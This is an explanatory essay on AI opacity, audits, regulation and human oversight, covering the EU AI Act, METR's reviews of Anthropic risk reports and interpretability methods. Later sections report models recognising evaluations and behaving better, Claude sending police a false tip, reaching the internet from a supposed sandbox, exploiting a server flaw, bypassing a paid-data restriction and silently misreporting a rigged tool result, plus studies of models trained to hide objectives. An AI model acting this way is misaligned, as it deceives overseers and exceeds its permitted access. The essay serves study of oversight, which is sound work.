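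Auditors with legal powers can often settle a question about a pattern of decisions without explaining how the model works. Cobbe and colleagues mention complaints that the algorithm behind Apple's credit card gave men higher limits than women. Customers could only compare their own limit with their spouse's, but New York's Department of Financial Services examined records of nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

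Access to documents has its own risks. Cobbe and colleagues warn of "strategic opacity", where an organisation deliberately presents information in a form that others can't use. For example, a vendor could hide one bad test result by sending the auditor 200,000 pages. Incomplete records can also mislead an auditor about the source of a problem. If the bank has logged every score but not the clerks' corrections to the forms, the auditor may blame the tool for mistakes that somebody made at the counter.

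### What EU authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give some authorities access. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system. They can get its source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and if tests and checks using the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request the documentation that the Act requires. If that is not enough to tell whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests.

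The article on source code does not mention weights, which matter more for a trained network. The Act is clearer about the private certification bodies that assess certain systems before sale. As a last resort, they can examine the trained model, including its relevant parameters. But the Act lets the vendor of a credit-scoring tool assess its own product, so the first outsider with a right to look inside may be an authority investigating a complaint. The authority will have little to enforce against the vendor until the high-risk rules apply, and the European Commission has proposed delaying them.

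The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer refuses.

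These are strong remedies for relative opacity. But if the developer's engineers don't know why a model behaves as it does, the Commission's experts won't know at first either, and they will have less experience with the model.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor asks a language model 3,000 medical questions and none of the answers is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, and each test is an independent draw from the questions that people really ask, the chance of this result is

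(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of answers are dangerous. If n clean tests are run and n is large, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

If people ask the model a million questions a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000. To lower the limit to one a day, the auditor would need about three million clean tests, and someone would have to judge every answer. If the judges miss half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles.

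The tests also have to be independent. An auditor might write 30 questions and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and ages. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 versions amount to only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The greater danger is that real use differs from the tests. Suppose a model receives a million questions a day, and 2% are in languages that the auditor did not include. The model could answer all 20,000 of those dangerously and still pass every test. People who want a dangerous answer also choose their questions deliberately, and somebody who finds a wording that works can post it online for thousands of others to copy. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

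Some of this opacity is relative, because the developer knows which languages its customers use and could give the auditor a random sample of real questions with personal details removed. But nobody knows how people will use the model next year. A machine-checked proof would not help, because nobody can state "no dangerous medical advice" as a theorem.

Similar arithmetic applies to searches of records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but a search that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Such a search would also be more likely to find incidents like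 the known ones than incidents of a kind nobody had thought of.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

People rely on many processes they can't follow. Durán and Formanek, who defined opacity in terms of checking steps, also have a theory of when this is reasonable, called computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. In the same way, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can check all its steps.

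Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence for reliability. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether different models of the same thing agree. They can look at the record of successes and failures with similar methods, and they can draw on the judgement of experts in building and assessing the simulation.

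Beisbart objects that they conflate two of these tasks. Validation can show that a simulation matches the world, but it does not help check the simulation's steps. The criticism is fair but matters less for an auditor, who often wants to know whether to trust a result and doesn't need to check the steps.

The theory gives weaker support to trained networks than to simulations. Engineers can verify that a climate model's program solves the equations written for it. The loan tool has no such equations, and although its engineers can verify that the network multiplies and adds correctly, this does not show that it has learned a sensible rule. Trust in the tool therefore has to rest mainly on its record and on comparisons with what borrowers did, and both may be out of date after the next update.

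The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its repayment data come almost entirely from applicants the tool approved, so a tool that wrongly refused half of all good applicants could still have an excellent record.

An old objection to reliabilism, the generality problem, is that the theory leaves open which process to measure. Suppose the tool judges 990 out of 1,000 applicants correctly, but eight of its ten mistakes concern a group of 20 self-employed people who have recently moved house. It is 99% reliable for applicants in general and 60% reliable for this group. A bank could correctly cite the first figure, and a refused applicant from the group could correctly cite the second. An auditor has to decide which groups to examine, and would need to suspect that moving house mattered before examining this one.

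### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second report on the risks of catastrophe from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

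Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Based on any one line alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

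It is reasonable to combine weak pieces of evidence into a stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an examiner starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. A safe model always passes each of two tests, and a misaligned one passes each only 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.25% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose that half of all misaligned models would recognise both tests and behave well, while the other half pass at the same rate as before. A model that passes both then has about an 11% chance of being misaligned. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its report, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

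Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of these changes affected the conclusions.

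Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was an ordinary case of relative opacity, and reading the missing passages was enough to correct the three readers' understanding. But they had only the full report, so they could not look for examples that Anthropic had left out of it.

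METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. A reader who saw only the word "low" in both documents could easily miss how different the reasons were. An argument from limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence that the risk from their successors will be low.

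The doubt about methods is an example of expert-wide opacity, because METR did not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a better test. Researchers can test the methods by planting a hidden objective in a model and seeing whether auditors find it, as Anthropic has done, but finding a planted objective does not guarantee that auditors would find one that arose by accident.

### Who gets to see the evidence

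Anthropic changed its terms while METR was finishing the review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would remove the systems' relative opacity to METR, but they would remain opaque wherever Anthropic does not understand them either.

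Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

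The first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of the related evidence on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and included a table describing what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure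 how to combine it. Other scientists would most want to see the data in such cases, because the conclusion depends heavily on the interpreter's judgement.

Cotra has argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outsiders usually have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can easily tell a careful evaluator from one that wants to please the company. Publication also lets competitors copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who gain less than the companies do from moving fast. Cotra concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything. For instance, METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face explained its methods but left out the prompts and code behind its analysis.

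Redaction does not always matter much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. This statement helps readers judge how far they can rely on the published evidence, but they still have to trust METR. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for that trust for exact claims, such as that a company ran a particular test on a particular model, but not for a judgement that the risk is low.

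METR can ask questions and pass judgement, as Bovens requires of a forum, but it can't fine anyone. Its criticism can still have consequences. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside access to advanced models still depends on developers' discretion, so a company that disliked such criticism could withdraw it. The European Commission would be harder to shut out, but it would need examiners as experienced as METR's to make good use of what it can demand.

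## Human oversight while a system is running

An overseer, the person who watches a system while it works, has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and step in before anyone gets hurt. That leaves much less time than courts have, since they deal with harm that has already happened, or auditors, who can spend weeks on one question. An explanation that takes an expert three days to produce might help Marta win her case against the pump company, but it would have come too late to prevent her seizure.

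Suppose Marta's insulin pump had shown each dose on a screen for a minute before delivering it. She usually gets 4 units with lunch, and today the screen shows 12.

| What Marta has to know | The answer | Where she could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What the pump is doing | It is about to deliver 12 units. | The screen |
| When it is unreliable | A common painkiller distorts the sensor's signal. | A warning based on clinical trials |
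| How to stop it | She holds down a button, then injects the right dose by hand. | The instructions, and some practice |

None of these answers describes how the network calculates a dose, and a trial can reveal the problem with the painkiller without explaining it. Knowing how to stop the pump includes knowing what to do next, because Marta can't go without insulin for long.

Understanding the mechanism would help most in situations that nobody has tested. No trial could have warned Marta about a new virus. But if the engineers had known that the network relied on a single sensor reading, even when that reading changed suddenly, they could have told her to be careful whenever she was ill. Opacity to all experts therefore affects overseers indirectly, by leaving gaps in the warnings they receive.

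An overseer who can't explain a system can still catch its mistakes if they have some other evidence of what the right answer is. Even without a warning, Marta can see that 12 units is three times her usual dose. If the loan tool gives an applicant a score of 0.794, the clerk at the bank can check the entries on the form but has no idea what the score should have been.

### What the AI Act requires

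Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it or sells it under their own name, to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people.

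Article 14 requires that a system enable the people overseeing its use to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

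Neither article requires a full explanation of how the system works, so a vendor could comply even if no expert could state the rule its network had learned. But the vendor can't warn anyone about a weakness it hasn't discovered, and its duty to warn covers only known or foreseeable dangers.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, made the proposed delay law without rewriting either article. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission can also limit the duties for some of these products where other EU laws already protect people at least as well.

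If the vendor puts its loan tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. Ordinary retraining may not count as such a change. The bank could therefore use an old tool for years without the instructions that a new one would need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

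The European Union also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which covers all deployers. Deployers must now support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent will apply only to high-risk systems.

Another amendment could help a bank that uses a general-purpose AI system to judge applicants' covering letters. Because this use is high-risk, the bank may become the provider and take on a provider's duties. The original provider then has to tell the bank about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

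### How an update can mislead an experienced doctor

An overseer's knowledge of when a system is unreliable can suddenly go out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate update opacity with a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. It analyses brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. The doctors have no time to study how it works, but after eight months they know from experience when to trust it.

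A software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners then alters the images, so the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. The update does not require a new assessment under the AI Act because the system still meets the standards set for it.

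An average can hide a change like this. Suppose the system advises on 900 younger patients and 100 older ones, and is right 90% of the time for both groups. After an update, it is right for 92% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones. It now gets 908 cases right instead of 900, although its error rate for older patients has doubled.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding when to tell users about an update. The provider chooses several measures of how well the system works and records their values when a hospital starts using it. After each update, it calculates

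d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|,

where the b's are the original values and the a's are the new ones. If d exceeds a chosen threshold, the provider has to disclose the change, even if the system still meets every legal standard.

With a threshold of 0.05, if the provider measures only overall accuracy, the update in the example gives d = 0.008 and nobody gets a warning. If the provider measures accuracy separately for each age group, d = 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, and the doctors get a warning. The rule therefore depends on somebody having thought to measure older patients separately.

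The rule compares each version with the original, so a series of small updates will eventually trigger a warning. But a doctor who joined in the seventh month learned to use a later version. To know whether an update would surprise that doctor, the hospital would have to compare it with the version in use when the doctor joined.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest showing doctors in an emergency a short on-screen notice that identifies the patients for whom the advice may differ, with a summary one click away and a full record for auditors. Doctors can then see where to be careful without an explanation of how the weights changed.

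In one hypothetical case, a hospital's system is updated without notice to staff. Four days later, a registrar, a hospital doctor in specialist training, follows the system's advice and keeps for monitoring a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre. The patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system met its standards, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the update.

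Ferrario and Hatherley want hospitals to confirm that they have received each notice, so that a reviewer can later trace who knew what. This would make it harder for a provider to change a system without telling hospitals. It could also shift blame onto a tired registrar who clicked "OK" on a night shift, so a reviewer should ask whether the registrar had a realistic chance to read the notice and act on it.

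### Whether people catch the mistakes

People with the right training and information can still miss an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

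| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had the X-rays in front of them and did not need to know how the supposed AI worked to disagree with it.

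A second overseer might not help much. If two inexperienced radiologists had rated each of those X-rays independently, both would still have been wrong on about 64% of them. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap more, since both would have seen the same suggestion.

Radiologists may take more care when a real patient's health is at stake. But a useful product would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

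Some of those misses were hasty key presses. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could take back their last answer. This is a good argument for a short delay before a decision takes effect, though a delay would not help somebody who had stopped looking.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict where she was going. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in such a situation, had been looking at a phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for not supervising its drivers properly.

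Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The driver was at fault for looking away, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, and could have foreseen that the person's attention would wander.

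In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

A bank could gather this evidence cheaply by putting 100 applications with known errors in front of its clerks over several months and counting how many they caught. Airports test their staff similarly by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the clerks caught only 20 of the errors, the bank could hardly tell a regulator that human review made the tool safe. Researchers have also tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes, with mixed results.

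### Judgement without an explanation

Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful about overseers. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people can responsibly use a system they do not fully understand if they have good character, well-trained judgement and a basic knowledge of what the system does. They focus on the military, which already tries to train people in all three.

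In one example, security staff use an opaque system that flags possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. Someone reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and prevents any further action. Nobody has to find out what in the training data led to the mistake. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon out of its operator's range, there might be nobody who could stop the attack.

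The example works because the video gives the overseer independent evidence. If the system had flagged the person because of a pattern in their phone calls, the absence of a weapon would prove very little, and even an overseer with good judgement could not tell whether the pattern meant anything. The overseer would need an explanation of the flag, or other evidence, to act on it responsibly.

Wood and Rebera accept that a person with formal power to intervene may not have real control. For example, no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. If a system flags 400 people during an eight-hour shift, one overseer has 72 seconds for each. A commander who wants careful decisions may have to limit the number of flags as well as train the staff.

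One response is to have another machine oversee the system, since it would not get tired. Wood and Rebera think this is sometimes appropriate, but argue that people can respond to a situation in ways that nobody could reduce to rules. If somebody could, they suggest, those abilities would probably have been programmed into the machines already.

This is not a strong argument against systems that learn, because neural networks recognise faces very well even though nobody has written down a complete set of rules for doing so. Wood and Rebera also give a better reason to keep a person in charge, which is that a person can take moral responsibility for a decision and can be made to justify it to a court.

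They point out that a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to shoot. The poet Robert Graves described such a reason in his memoir of the First World War. Through his telescopic sight he saw a German soldier taking a bath, and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. The two soldiers had the same information but made different decisions.

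A military court would find it hard to say which of two overseers had the better judgement. Wood and Rebera accept that many of the qualities they value can't be measured, and want armed forces to train people in them anyway. That seems reasonable, but it leaves a commander with little evidence to give an investigator who asks whether an overseer was fit for the job. Tests with planted errors would at least show whether the overseer noticed obvious mistakes.

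### Not knowing that it happened

An overseer can't apply this judgement to an event they never hear about. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although Anthropic noted that the website contained no description of the killer (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

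Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Much of the reason the model sent the tip was easy to find. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. Anyone who read the instructions could have spotted that gap in July without examining the model's weights. But nobody had any reason to ask why the model had sent the tip until the company noticed it.

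Not knowing that something happened and not knowing why are different problems that need different remedies. To detect that a model has sent a false tip, a company needs complete records, alerts for unusual actions and somebody to respond to the alerts. Explaining why the model invented a sighting instead of leaving the form blank may require experiments that nobody has designed yet.

The January break-in also went unnoticed until Anthropic discovered it in August. According to Anthropic, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The people running the test were wrong about the network connection, which a technician could have checked.

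The false tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

The company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This description is useful to an overseer because it suggests watching closely whenever a model gets stuck, but it does not explain what in the training produced the habit. It does not seem to fit the false tip very well, since nothing had blocked the model from submitting the form.

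People can't watch everything that such models do. One person reading a transcript per minute, without sleeping, would take about 915 years to get through the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after the January incident came to light. Human overseers of AI agents therefore have to rely on software, including other AI models, to select what they review.

Anthropic intervened before it had a full explanation. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Confirming this may become more difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic could keep internet access off, but it would then learn less about how its models behave on real websites.

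## Whether interpretability research reduces either kind

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computation. A monitor that reads only the model's outputs can miss computation that doesn't appear in them. Where interpretability research succeeds, it first reduces opacity to experts, because most of its methods require access to the model's internals (white-box access). It reduces opacity to users, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused, only if somebody passes the findings on to them.

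### Three ways to investigate a false report

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of software tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one case. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

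Testing can show that this happens and how often, but it is much harder to tell from the outputs whether the model overlooked the tool's answer, preferred its own, or intended to hide the difference.

One method looks for features, the concepts that a model's activations represent. At each word or part of a word, a layer of the model produces thousands of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers usually can't interpret these numbers one by one because each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The usual explanation is that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

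A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It learns a direction d for each feature and rewrites an activation h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and, in the classic version, also the sum of the strengths, so most features end up at zero. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so it picks the third feature. Researchers then name that feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

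In the rigged problem, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question. The model had computed an answer before the tool returned anything.

A second method traces circuits, the routes by which features affect each other and the output. An attribution graph estimates each contribution, roughly by multiplying a feature's strength by the effect of a small increase in it. In an invented example, the feature "ends with 91" has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for answering 491, so it contributes 2. The feature "ends with 92" has a strength of 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the score for 492, so it contributes 1.2, and the model answers 491. In the real graph, the model drew on both the tool's result and its own earlier answer, but more strongly on the earlier answer.

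The third method translates activations into text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt version is h′, training reduces the average of

‖h − h′‖²,

the squared distance between the two. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the formula rewards a description for being true, or even readable. It stays readable mainly because the researchers first train the copies on ordinary summaries.

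The descriptions of the rigged problem also suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the mismatch then and had not planned to deceive anyone. Someone investigating a false report would want to know whether the model had planned it.

An engineer could also test part of this explanation without any of the three methods, by giving the model a problem too hard for it to solve unaided. If the model had been preferring its own answers to the tool's, it should report the tool's answer to this problem.

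### What the model's answers leave out

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than tracing a circuit, but the reply may be wrong. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers asked a model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the standard method of carrying the 1. The circuit instead had two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, so a test of its arithmetic would not have exposed the false explanation.

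Models can also withhold information that their activations contain. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that denied having any information about a user's gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female".

In a preliminary study in *Circuits Updates* by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), a model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the fall to features for harm and refusal, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the circuit, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it.

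Auditors have a reason to look inside a model, since it may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. An auditor who read only the model's answers would have had no reason to discount the results of the destructive-behaviour test.

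The text method has also helped engineers repair a model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the question. This led researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

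### How often the methods find what they are looking for

These are success stories, which researchers are more likely to publish than failures. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only part of the computation.

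A fairer test is to plant a hidden objective in a model and see who can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted an automated grader would score highly, even where the grader was wrong. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of such graders, from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Four teams who had not been told the objective investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send it prompts did not.

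The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents to repeat the investigation many times. Agents using a sparse autoencoder succeeded if it had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed if it had not. The autoencoder may therefore have served mostly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

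Without the training data, agents that used natural language autoencoders found the hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. If an agent succeeds 12% of the time, ten attempts on the same model have a 72% chance of including at least one success, but somebody then has to pick out the right report from the ten. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, did not reveal the objective.

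A test with only one planted secret is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

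| Tools | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another AI system that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool needed no access to activations. The honesty tool made results worse because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. Tools that use model internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

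Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they could help in particular cases. With ordinary conversation, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It found the bias in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with the tool in the second row of the table. Evidence like the autoencoder's helps only an investigator who can think of the right hypothesis. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, the autoencoder found features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

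Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. It compared their ability to detect harmful requests with that of a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained on labelled examples. The simpler method did better, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Natural behaviour is harder to explain

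Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the researchers gave a model a short piece of code that picks a random whole number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They had at least partly explained a natural error without reading any activations.

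The researchers then asked AI systems to predict the results of thousands of such changes. Some saw only the original exchange. Others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. This was true for both models studied and for all three families of AI system that made the predictions. Three of the researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

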